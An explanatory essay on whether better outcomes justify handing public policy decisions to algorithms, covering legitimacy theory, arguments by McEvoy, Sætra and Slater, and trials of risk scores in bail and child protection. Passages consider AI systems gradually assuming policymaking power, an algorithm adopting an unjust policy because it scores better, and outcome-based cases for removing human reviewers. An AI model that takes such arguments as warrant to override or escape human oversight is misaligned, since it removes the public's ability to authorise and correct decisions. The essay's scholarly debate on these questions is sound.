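# Can good outcomes justify handing public policy decisions to algorithms?

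## What is being delegated, and what would make it legitimate?

Algorithmic delegation in government means giving a computer procedure the power to settle public questions, either outright or in practice. The procedure, or algorithm, turns information into a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, and can be either a fixed formula with a dozen weights or a trained AI model. Police in Spain use an algorithm to help decide how closely to protect women from violent partners, courts in the United States use them to judge the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and Polish job centres used one for five years to sort the unemployed.

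Some philosophers think governments should go further and let algorithms decide policy, or at least consult them, wherever the results would be better. Their opponents answer that producing good results does not by itself confer the right to rule. The debate draws on arguments that predate computers, about technocracy, in which experts govern because of their expertise, and epistocracy, in which power goes to those who know more. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. He distinguishes this from the science-fiction case in which machines seize power.

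### Policy choices and rulings on single cases

A policy choice sets a general rule or allocation for many people, while a ruling decides what happens to one of them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring formula that combined the two. A caseworker entered a claimant's answers to a questionnaire, and the software added up points and assigned the claimant to one of three profiles, which determined the training and job schemes open to them. Each assignment was a ruling. The labour ministry had made the policy choice earlier, when it tuned the formula to place about 60% of the unemployed in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. Long after parliament had finished considering the matter, the ministry changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. People still made the policy choice,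 but they made it by adjusting the formula, where neither parliament nor the public saw it.

The difference affects what counts as a mistake. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system for allotting state-provided carers whose form asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. The form was obviously flawed, but policy choices rarely have such a clear right answer. A tool that predicts reoffending will flag some people who would not have reoffended and clear some who will, and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Reasonable people will differ, as Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, over how many needless detentions to accept for each crime prevented.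 Better prediction can reduce both errors, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the ones that remain.

A system that handles only individual cases may still contain a policy. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, software can apply a rule that people wrote, copy judgements that people used to make informally, or learn a new rule from data about past outcomes. When software learns the rule, nobody has written down in advance which facts should count, so an agency that buys such a tool to process cases also gets part of its policy from it. Even a rule that people wrote can change when programmers turn it into code, because they have to decide how to apply any vague parts of the statute.

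### From advice to decision

An algorithm can play a small part in a decision or make it entirely. In the smallest role, it advises an official, who asks for a forecast, weighs it with everything else and decides. In a larger role, its output is a default that takes effect unless an official overrides it. In the largest role, its output is the decision and nobody reviews it.

Writers often borrow terms from the debate about military robots. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, under which a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a human out of the loop takes no part. Danaher applies these terms to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, software picks people to audit only when an inspector asks it to. With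 a human on the loop, it constantly sifts records and issues recommendations or even court summonses without being prompted, and officials choose whether to act on them. With the human out of the loop, the software does all of this itself.

These positions match advice, default and unreviewed decision only roughly, because they describe where the official stands in the process, not how much the official does there. Spain's VioGén system shows how much an official's formal role can differ from what the official does. Officers ask a woman who has reported violence a set of questions, and the software turns her answers into a risk score. The score guides how much protection she gets, from an occasional discreet check to a guard on her house. Officers may overrule the score, and they are trained to do so when the evidence warrants it. They accepted it about 95% of the time, according to The New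 York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* gave the same figure and traced it to a 2014 study, so the newspaper's figure may also date from then. Polish caseworkers seem to have deferred at least as often, since they corrected fewer than 4% of the profiles.

If a score is usually right, a conscientious officer will usually agree with it, so a high rate of agreement does not prove deference. Advice has become delegation when the official would have accepted a wrong score too, and the 95% agreement rate alone does not show whether that happened. The New York Times found that dozens of murdered women had earlier been rated at low or no risk, but this does not show it either. About 85% of the victims in Spain's active cases had such a rating, and some such deaths would occur even if officers checked every score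 carefully. Officials' working conditions are better evidence. Polish caseworkers had to give a justification only when they departed from the software's suggestion, which made agreeing easier than disagreeing. As Danaher notes, an official who cannot follow how the algorithm reached its result is also poorly equipped to second-guess it.

European law has addressed the same problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to lenders and maintained that the lenders made the decisions. When a woman whom a lender had refused asked about her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as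 *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred it had recognised that, if SCHUFA's position were accepted, the agency would owe no further explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could give none because it did not know the weights. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision wherever a lender drew strongly on it. The case concerned private credit, and the meaning of "strongly" is open to dispute, but the court based its ruling on what determined the outcome in practice rather than on the formal division of labour.

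Keeping an official in place can also misdirect blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that such arrangements differ in what they can achieve and often fail for reasons outside the human's control. It calls for lawmakers to assign responsibility accordingly, so that the official does not become a scapegoat.

### Doing good, having the right and winning acceptance

The argument for delegation appeals to outcomes, and the moral theory closest to it is consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes the theory's basic form as the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. A past promise matters only through the effects of breaking it. Classic utilitarianism adds further claims, including that pleasure is the only good and that the right act produces the largest net total of it. A consequentialist can reject these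 additions and count freedom, fairness or respect for rights among the goods a policy can bring about. They may then regard a loss of self-government as a real drawback of delegation even if incomes rise. The theory also does not require people to decide by calculating outcomes, since a standard of rightness is different from a method of deciding.

Suppose a government plans to let an algorithm set the eligibility rules for housing aid. We can ask whether the plan would do good, whether the people behind it have the right to settle the matter this way (legitimacy), and whether the public believes they have that right (perceived legitimacy). Discussions of algorithms often confuse these questions, partly because "legitimate" is also an everyday word of approval.

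The philosopher John Simmons distinguished between a state's justification and its legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, on his view, a successful argument that having a state is morally better than having none would justify the state. It would not show that any particular state may create and enforce a duty to obey, which Simmons thinks requires the actual consent of its citizens. Few people accept such a strict condition, because hardly any government meets it, but one can reject it and keep the distinction. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of the laws against murder in apartheid South Africa, which were permissible to enforce, all things considered, though the regime had no right to rule. Conversely, an elected parliament can have the right to pass a foolish law.

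The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for the faith that people have in an authority. Many social scientists follow him, with good reason, since that faith helps explain why people obey. But people can also have faith in an authority that doesn't deserve it. Enron, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect public belief to be an especially poor guide to whether algorithms are legitimate, because algorithms blend into daily services, seem objective and are often protected by commercial secrecy. They still think public opinion matters, because a system that people refuse to use achieves little, and the fear of losing public support can push those in charge to behave better.

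### Where a right to decide might come from

Philosophers disagree about what makes a way of deciding legitimate, and their accounts fall into three broad families.

Instrumentalists hold that a decision procedure is legitimate because, and to the extent that, it produces good results. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, measure results by closeness to an ideally equal distribution, and accept that political equality may be sacrificed if doing so increases equality overall. A recent book by M. Brinkmann takes a similar view. *Review Of "An Instrumentalist Theory Of Political Legitimacy" By M. Brinkmann* summarises it as holding that consent, democracy and fair procedure are valuable only so far as they promote justice. Danaher wondered in a footnote whether there were any pure instrumentalists, but these three come close. Instrumentalism is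 narrower than consequentialism, since a person could judge governments purely by how well they protect rights and still think that a private promise is binding regardless of the outcome.

Proceduralists judge a decision's legitimacy by how it was made. On the pure version, a proper democratic process makes its result legitimate, whatever the result's quality. The usual argument is that citizens share no standard for a good outcome, so the most anyone can ask for is a fair way of settling the dispute. David Estlund objected that flipping a coin is fair too. Proceduralists reply that democracy offers a kind of equality that a coin does not, since nobody has to live under decisions in which someone else had more say. *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism* (Destri 2020) treats instrumentalism and proceduralism as the two main ways to defend democratic legitimacy. In the case of the housing algorithm,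 an instrumentalist would ask who ends up housed, while a proceduralist would ask who adopted the algorithm and whether the citizens it governs had an equal say.

Mixed accounts require some degree of both good outcomes and fair procedure. Danaher prefers them because each pure view seems to permit too much. Judging only by results would allow a court to mistreat witnesses whenever cruelty made its verdicts more accurate, while judging only by procedure would leave no grounds to criticize a process that treated everyone with respect but reliably ended in disaster. An instrumentalist can answer that the witness's suffering is itself an outcome, and Danaher grants that the border between outcome and procedure is fuzzy. His mixed view doesn't require him to draw that border, since the witness's treatment counts either way. But someone must still decide how much participation a given gain in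 accuracy is worth.

### Answers to the wrong question

Stone and Mittelstadt found that writers on automated decisions often discuss something close to the right to decide instead of the right itself. Some discuss whether people accept the decisions. Waldman and Martin, for example, called in 2022 for more attention to when people perceive algorithmic policy decisions as legitimate. Others appeal to qualities of the decisions, such as accuracy, efficiency or fairness, while Calo and Citron appeal to the expertise of the officials who use the system. Stone and Mittelstadt sort these arguments using the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they exercise it and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how power is exercised, so they don't explain why one body rather than another has the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a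 friend who is hopeless with money. A shrewd and kind investor might manage the friend's savings far better but would still have no right to take them over.

The charge applies to at least one of its targets. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan begin their chapter by explaining that institutions need people to see them as broadly aligned with social values, which is perceived legitimacy. A few paragraphs later, they define their subject as whether using automated methods is morally justifiable at all, which is closer to justification. Yet in the same chapter they insist that legitimacy comes before fairness, a point Stone and Mittelstadt cite with approval.

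The word "confusion" is harder to defend against a convinced instrumentalist, who thinks that good results confer the right to decide. On that view, accuracy is evidence about who should hold power, so citing it is not a mistake. Stone and Mittelstadt know this position and side with the philosophers who reject it. Their reading of the literature, which covers a selection of works rather than a systematic sample, shows that many writers skipped the argument between instrumentalists and their critics, but not which side is right.

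Stone and Mittelstadt also ask who receives the power. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a risk tool made by the company Northpointe, the company gained an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. They argue that anyone whose design choices give them new power over other people's interests must acquire a right to exercise it, unless existing law already gives them one. Consent will seldom provide that right, since a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use the software. They see more promise in democratic authorisation, in which legislatures and regulators set the terms and leave the technical work to experts, much as insurance law constrains insurers without setting individual premiums. This assumes that someone can tell the technical work from the policy, but in Poland the choice of who would qualify for help looked to outsiders like the calibration of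 a formula.

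## How does the argument from better outcomes run?

Fiona McEvoy gives one version of the argument in *Political Machines* (2019), where she defends a duty to consult AI systems. Her reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials have a moral obligation to make the best decisions they can with the abilities and resources they have.
2. Good intentions and hard work do not satisfy that obligation. Where a provably better method of deciding is available at reasonable cost, officials must adopt it unless they have an exceptional or overriding reason not to.
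3. Human political judgement is often unreliable.
4. An accurate and ethical AI system would make political judgements more reliably.
5. Therefore, once such a system exists and has proved itself, governments must consult it on all matters of public business.

Politicians and civil servants would have to take the system's suggestions seriously and reconsider their own opinions in light of them, but they could still decide otherwise. McEvoy accepts that AI systems can absorb unfair patterns from their data, and she did not think any existing system met her ethical standard. Until one does, governments may experiment with AI advisers but have no duty to.

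The United Arab Emirates planned to give its National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory seat in the cabinet from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* also describes it as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards. On McEvoy's argument, a government may appoint such an adviser before the system has been shown to work well, but has a duty to listen to it only afterwards.

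McEvoy draws mostly on psychology to argue that human judgement is unreliable. One of her examples is a study of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania, which found that the best ones were usually small. The Gates Foundation spent $1.7 billion on creating small schools, and a US government department joined in. But the worst schools also tended to be small, because a school's average results vary more when it has fewer pupils. The example shows that well-funded and well-meaning people can misread evidence, but not that an AI system would have read it correctly, so McEvoy also cites decades of research in which statistical formulas matched or beat expert forecasters.

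### Why stop at consulting?

McEvoy's premises seem to support a stronger conclusion than the one she draws. If officials must adopt provably better methods, and leaving a decision to the system is provably better than making it themselves, they should leave it to the system. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an AI ruler that follows its own judgement about justice and the common good and is not bound by what voters want. He argues that a consistent instrumentalist, who values democracy only for its results, would be morally obliged to hand political decisions to such a ruler if it reliably governed better. Lechterman doesn't recommend this, but he thinks anyone troubled by the conclusion needs a better account of why democracy matters.

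McEvoy could reply that officials who consult a system do better than the system alone, perhaps because they have information about their constituents that it lacks. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends the related view that an AI system's output is one reason to weigh among others and does not replace human judgement. Whether this improves decisions depends on what the official adds. An official who is less accurate than the system and has no information it lacks will usually make its advice worse by adjusting it.

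She could also appeal to her exception for overriding reasons, which might include citizens' claim to be governed by other people. But that claim would need its own defence, and McEvoy says little about it except that people who live in democracies are attached to them.

Even if a government should only consult an algorithm, it may later let the algorithm decide. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a system called Landru that drafts laws using data about the whole population. Its proposals are so much better than the politicians' own that politicians start to adopt them unchanged. Much later, one politician departs from its advice, with bad results, and the outraged public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all policy from then on. Nobody seizes power, and each step looks sensible to people who judge by results.

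### The competence principle

McEvoy also has to explain why using a worse method is wrong and not just unfortunate. One reason she suggests is that officials promise to do their job well when they take office. Another is that governments ought to promote the greater good. She also draws on the philosopher Jason Brennan's "competence principle". Under this principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. The same applies if a generally competent body makes the decision incompetently or unreasonably. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan uses the principle to argue that only people who can demonstrate basic political competence should vote.

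Brennan argues from the example of a criminal jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant. He thinks the state may not knowingly enforce the verdict, even if it happens to be correct and even if the same jurors decided all their other cases well. He compares the jurors to a doctor who lets a witchdoctor choose a patient's medicine by reading letters in burning fat and alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient by taking such a risk, even if the letters spell out the right drug.

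A consequentialist can also condemn careless juries, since they will convict more innocent people. But a consequentialist would be objecting to the juries' effects over many cases, and could drop the objection if the drawbacks of retrials outweighed the benefits. Brennan gives each defendant a claim against a careless jury, even if juries do well on average. So when McEvoy relies on Brennan, her argument doesn't rest purely on outcomes, because the competence principle concerns what governments owe to each citizen.

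Brennan's principle also supports less than McEvoy needs. It requires officials to be competent, while she wants them to use the best method available. A health ministry that handled epidemics well, but slightly worse than an algorithm, would fail McEvoy's standard without violating Brennan's. Similarly, *Against Democracy Epistocracy*, a critique of Brennan, argues that citizens may have a right against undue risk, but that not every risk above zero is undue.

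In the critique's quotation from Brennan's later book, political decisions have presumed authority only if competent bodies make them competently "and in good faith". McEvoy's quotation has "or" instead of "and", which would excuse the sincere but incompetent officials she wants to criticise.

Even where the principle disqualifies an official, it doesn't establish who should replace them. Brennan says this explicitly to avoid what David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that knowing more entitles someone to command. He claims only that incompetence is a reason to withhold power, and he allows that other moral principles may also restrict who gets it. He thinks expected consequences matter too, and since nobody knows how well a voting test would work, he suggests trying one in a single American state first.

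### Letting the system choose the policies

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, considers giving AI itself the power to make policy. He argues that the first task of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and that the policies that best serve those values should become law. If AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics, he argues, it should have the power to do so there. Sætra assumes for the sake of argument that AI will be better, and says that readers can disregard the paper if it never is.

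He asks readers to imagine that a society has discovered a "magical decision box" that takes goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, its policies have clearly outperformed those of human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it arrives at them. He then asks whether the society should use it.

Sætra considers five objections. People may need political activity to flourish, they may reject a government as illegitimate if they take no part in it, and machines may be unfit to make moral decisions. The system's reasoning may also be opaque, and it may be unclear who is accountable for its mistakes. He concludes that none of these defeats the proposal if people keep control of society's fundamental goals and can supervise the system, override it and have a backup for when it fails. They might set the goals through a reduced version of representative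 democracy or through new forms of mass participation. He also thinks politics could become more accessible if citizens debated values and left the details to machines.

His objection, as he words it, is about perceived legitimacy, or what people "will not deem" legitimate. Giving citizens a say over goals might lead them to accept the system without establishing that it has a right to decide everything else.

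The division between goals and policies is also hard to maintain, as Sætra partly concedes when he says that technical issues are political too. One of his examples is a system that adjusts a country's response to a pandemic according to how much risk the society will tolerate and at what economic cost. A general commitment to health and prosperity wouldn't determine how many deaths to accept to keep shops open. Citizens would have to either specify that trade-off precisely, and so make much of the policy themselves, or leave it vague and let the system or its designers make the policy. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he was more cautious, saying that every government contains some technocracy but that we should be wary of going "all out".

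### Comparing expected losses

A consequentialist can compare the expected loss when officials decide with the expected loss when algorithms do, without having to ask whether either is competent in the abstract. To calculate expected loss, they multiply the loss from each possible result by its probability and add up the products.

Suppose that a panel of experts sets a country's epidemic policy, and that on average its choices cost 1,000 life-years, including the cost of its occasional blunders. (A life-year is one year of one person's life.) An algorithm's policy would normally cost 900, but there is a 1% chance that it fails badly and costs 15,000. The government could also let the algorithm decide subject to human review. Suppose that reviewers catch half the failures in time and restore the ordinary loss of 900. The figures are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

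| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected loss in life-years |
|---|---|---|
| The panel decides | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The algorithm decides without review | 0.99 × 900 + 0.01 × 15,000 | 1,041 |
| The algorithm decides with review | 0.995 × 900 + 0.005 × 15,000 | 970.5 |

Although the algorithm beats the panel's average 99 times out of 100, it is the worst choice unless someone checks it, in which case it is the best. Someone who cares only about outcomes can therefore prefer supervised delegation to full delegation without believing that people have a right to a human decision-maker.

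Without review, the algorithm beats the panel only if its chance of failure is below about 0.7%. If that chance is 1%, reviewers need to catch only about 29% of failures for the supervised system to match the panel. They could also wrongly reject nearly 30% of the algorithm's sound policies before the advantage disappeared, assuming each was replaced with the panel's policy at a loss of 100 life-years. The time and money that review takes would reduce this margin.

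Real reviewers may not catch half the failures. Polish caseworkers questioned less than 1% of their software's recommendations, according to *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*. In the epidemic example, rejecting only 1% of the algorithm's policies could in principle catch every failure, but reviewers would have to know which 1% to reject, and that becomes harder as the system surpasses them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgement that everyone regards as superintelligent.

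The chance of failure is difficult to estimate. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of making a hundred decisions without a failure, so the magical decision box's clean record would be weaker evidence than it looks. Past performance is an even poorer guide if conditions change. Sætra notes that Covid-19 disrupted many machine-learning models because their developers had trained them on normal behaviour. An epidemic algorithm might work well in ordinary flu seasons but fail in the first weeks of a new disease, when the government needs it most.

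The comparison can also favor removing supervision. If the chance of failure fell to 0.1%, the unsupervised algorithm's expected loss would be about 914 life-years. Reviewers who caught half the failures would save only seven more life-years. If they also wrongly rejected more than about 7% of sound policies, they would do more harm than good, and on outcomes alone the government should dismiss them.

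### Where a further principle may be needed

Someone had to choose life-years as the measure for the calculation. That measure leaves out lost schooling and months of confinement, and it gives a year of life the same value whoever lives it. Consequentialism requires the best outcome, but we need a theory of value to identify it. McEvoy wants designers to build ethical values into the system. One method she cites has them specify the trade-offs between its objectives, so someone still has to choose those trade-offs. She replies to the worry about disputed outcomes that the system need only decide better than small groups of people do.

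Self-government may belong in the calculation too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) predicts that if AI becomes better at running regulatory programmes or the Federal Reserve, societies will have to decide how much effectiveness to give up for human participation. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that rule by superior decision-makers, human or artificial, would deprive a people of the chance to build a record of moral achievement together. A consequentialist could count this as a loss but would still have to value it in life-years.

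Even a government that agreed on all the values could lack a reason to think that the best performer may rule. Sætra's premises imply that the best policies should become law, but a parliament could achieve that by passing the system's proposals itself. To conclude that the system should hold the power, he also needs the instrumentalist claim that producing good results gives it a right to decide. Slater rejects that claim and argues that the public must authorise important decisions. He gives the analogy of an assistant who arranges a meeting or orders new furniture without being asked. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if they would have asked for the same thing the next day.

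Even a system with a right to decide might choose a policy that no government should adopt. Suppose the epidemic algorithm finds that it can save another fifty life-years by sealing off one poor district and denying its residents treatment. This lowers the expected loss, so the policy does better on the test. A consequentialist can reply that the injustice to the residents and the fear it would spread elsewhere should also count as losses. But if those losses are finite, saving enough life-years will outweigh them. Someone who thinks the policy would be wrong however many life-years it saved needs a principle that doesn't depend on the total loss.

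## Do algorithms make better public decisions?

The argument for consulting algorithms relies on research in which formulas matched or beat experts. Much of that research goes back to a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, which compared clinicians' predictions about people with those of formulas that combine the same facts in the same way every time. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 such comparisons about human health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

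In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl also drew on 136 studies and concluded that the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. That is a fair summary, though in many cases the two methods tied. Even then, the formula can be the better choice because it usually costs less than an expert's time.

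In these studies, both sides only had to predict one outcome, such as a relapse, and the researchers could later check who was right. Someone choosing an epidemic policy also has to know what each option would cause and how bad each result would be.

### Hungry judges and inconsistent ones

A formula is more consistent than people, who often give different answers to the same facts. Critics of human judgement often cite a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of about 1,100 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day. The share fell towards zero during each session and returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of refusing.

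That explanation works only if the cases heard before a break resemble those heard after it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that the parole boards did not hear cases in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping, and prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often at any time of day, usually came last in each session. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern persisted after they allowed for legal representation. Glöckner later used a simulation to suggest another possible cause. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with refusals. Hunger may still matter, but Danziger's study can't show how much.

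Courts that assign cases to judges at random provide better evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal justice, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases in which judges' decisions differed enormously despite random assignment. Some variation of this kind reflects values, since a lenient bail judge accepts more crime by released defendants to jail fewer harmless ones. But judges also seem to use less of the case file than they think. In one bail experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

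### The bail simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared an algorithm with judges' bail decisions in New York City. Kleinberg's team chose bail because the law limits bail judges to assessing risk. A sentencing judge may also care about deterrence or just punishment, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction may instead reflect those aims.

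The researchers trained a model on defendants whom judges had released. The model learned from recorded facts, such as age, current charge and criminal history, and from what each person did next, chiefly whether they returned to court. It then estimated how likely each new defendant was to fail to appear. The researchers simulated a rule that jailed people in order of predicted risk and compared the results with those of the judges' decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the rule could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as before, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The rule could achieve either gain while also reducing racial disparities.

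Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers could have assumed that they would behave like released defendants with the same age, charge and history. But a judge may have jailed someone because of something absent from the records, such as a gang tattoo, so the two groups may differ even when their records match. Statisticians call this difficulty the selective labels problem.

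Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of it by using differences between judges who drew their cases at random from the same pool. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants each, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, let the model jail the ten it considers riskiest, and look at the 80 who remain. The lenient judge released all of them, so their behaviour is on record. If eight of them missed court, compared with twelve of the 80 whom the strict judge released, the model was better than the strict judge at choosing whom else to jail. (These figures are invented.)

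The method can test only rules that are stricter than the most lenient judges. A more lenient rule would release people whom even those judges jailed, so the researchers had to run the simulation for those people under a range of assumptions. The estimate of how far jailing could fall is therefore less certain than the finding that strict judges choose the wrong people to jail.

The study also suggests where judges go wrong. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, did better than they did. Such a model copies a judge's habits but leaves out much of the day-to-day variation, so that variation probably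 made the judges' decisions worse.

Rambachan (2024, also described in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make the decisions in which those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether it was better to let the algorithm make every decision depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

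### Trials in the courts

The simulation assumed that the model's choices would take effect. When an official keeps the final decision, a good prediction may change nothing. Researchers can test whether it has an effect by giving officials the prediction in some cases, chosen at random, and withholding it in others.

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether a judge saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score based on age and criminal history. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In each case the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature. Because of the randomisation, the groups with and without the score should contain about the same proportion of defendants who would behave well if released. If the judge releases ten more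 of these defendants in one group, the judge must also have imposed ten fewer needless bail demands in that group. The researchers could therefore measure the change in mistakes without knowing the total.

They found no significant change. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 76% after seeing it, but they became no more accurate. The PSA would have done worse alone than the judge did, mostly because it recommended cash bail for more people who didn't need it. How much worse depends on the cost of each mistake, which the researchers expressed as

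loss = missed offenders + *w* × needless cash bail,

where each term is a share of all cases and *w* is how bad one needless bail demand is compared with one missed offender. For missed court dates, the judge alone clearly beat the score alone once *w* reached 1.63. For violent crime, 0.35 was enough. At no value of *w* between 0.01 and 100 did the score alone clearly win. These are interim results, from about 40% of the trial's cases.

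The PSA had a different effect in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 9,855 cases in four counties there. The Utah judges were harsher than the PSA, whereas the Wisconsin judge had been more lenient. Without seeing the score, the Utah judges demanded cash bail in about 53% of all cases even though the PSA would have recommended release. When they saw it, that fell to about 46%, and the share of defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

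Whether the Utah judges decided better with the score depends on what one counts as a harm. The more weight an analyst gives to the harm of cash bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which the judges decided better with the score. Under other weights, the ranking of decisions made with and without the score becomes unclear or can change.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Judges often override the advice, and in Virginia its influence on sentencing declined over time. Judges may therefore behave differently from the Spanish police officers who accepted about 95% of their system's scores.

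Overriding an algorithm can make decisions better or worse. Another study in the review, by Angelova and colleagues, looked at 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

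### Trials in child protection

Child protection agencies have had better results. In the United States, social workers must decide within minutes whether a report of abuse or neglect justifies an investigation, and they cannot visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in which teams of workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 for some families and not for others. The score predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Workers consulted it in at least 73% of decisions where it was available.

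Children in the group with the score had 29% fewer hospitalisations for injury, a drop of 6 percentage points. Workers investigated no more families than before, so the improvement came from choosing different ones. They had previously investigated Black children with low scores more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap narrowed. One strength of the study is that it measured harm from hospital records, which did not depend on the agency's own view of whether it had acted well. The trial also involved about 170 workers, whereas Grimon and Mills describe an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin experiment as a study of one judge.

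The workers achieved this by investigating children at greater risk of harm, whether or not the algorithm rated them highly. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score summed up the family's history and left more time for the new allegation, which the algorithm did not take into account. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. In the January 2025 version of their paper, they described the comparison as favourable to the workers but imprecise. In the August revision, they stated more firmly that workers with the score outperformed the algorithm. Both versions rely on an estimate because the algorithm did not decide any family's case alone in the trial.

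*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. The advice worked more directly in this trial. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital records, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the household that people were reporting. Taking a child from home also does serious harm if the prediction is wrong.

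A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found much less. It compared meetings in a large western county where, by an accident of the office software, teams could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to use a gentler form of inquiry more often. The effects were small, did not extend to high-risk reports and faded with time. The study was not randomised, and its main results concern the teams' decisions, so it does not show whether children were any safer.

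This evidence supports consulting algorithms more strongly than it supports always following them. The largest benefit came in an agency where workers treated the score as one more source of information, and in Wisconsin the score would have done worse by itself. But these were simple tools, and officials can improve more on a weak tool than on a strong one.

### Against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue for a presumption against using systems that predict what a person will do with machine learning and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that these systems don't deliver the accuracy, efficiency and fairness that developers promise, and that better design will not easily fix the faults. They therefore think developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone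 deploys it.

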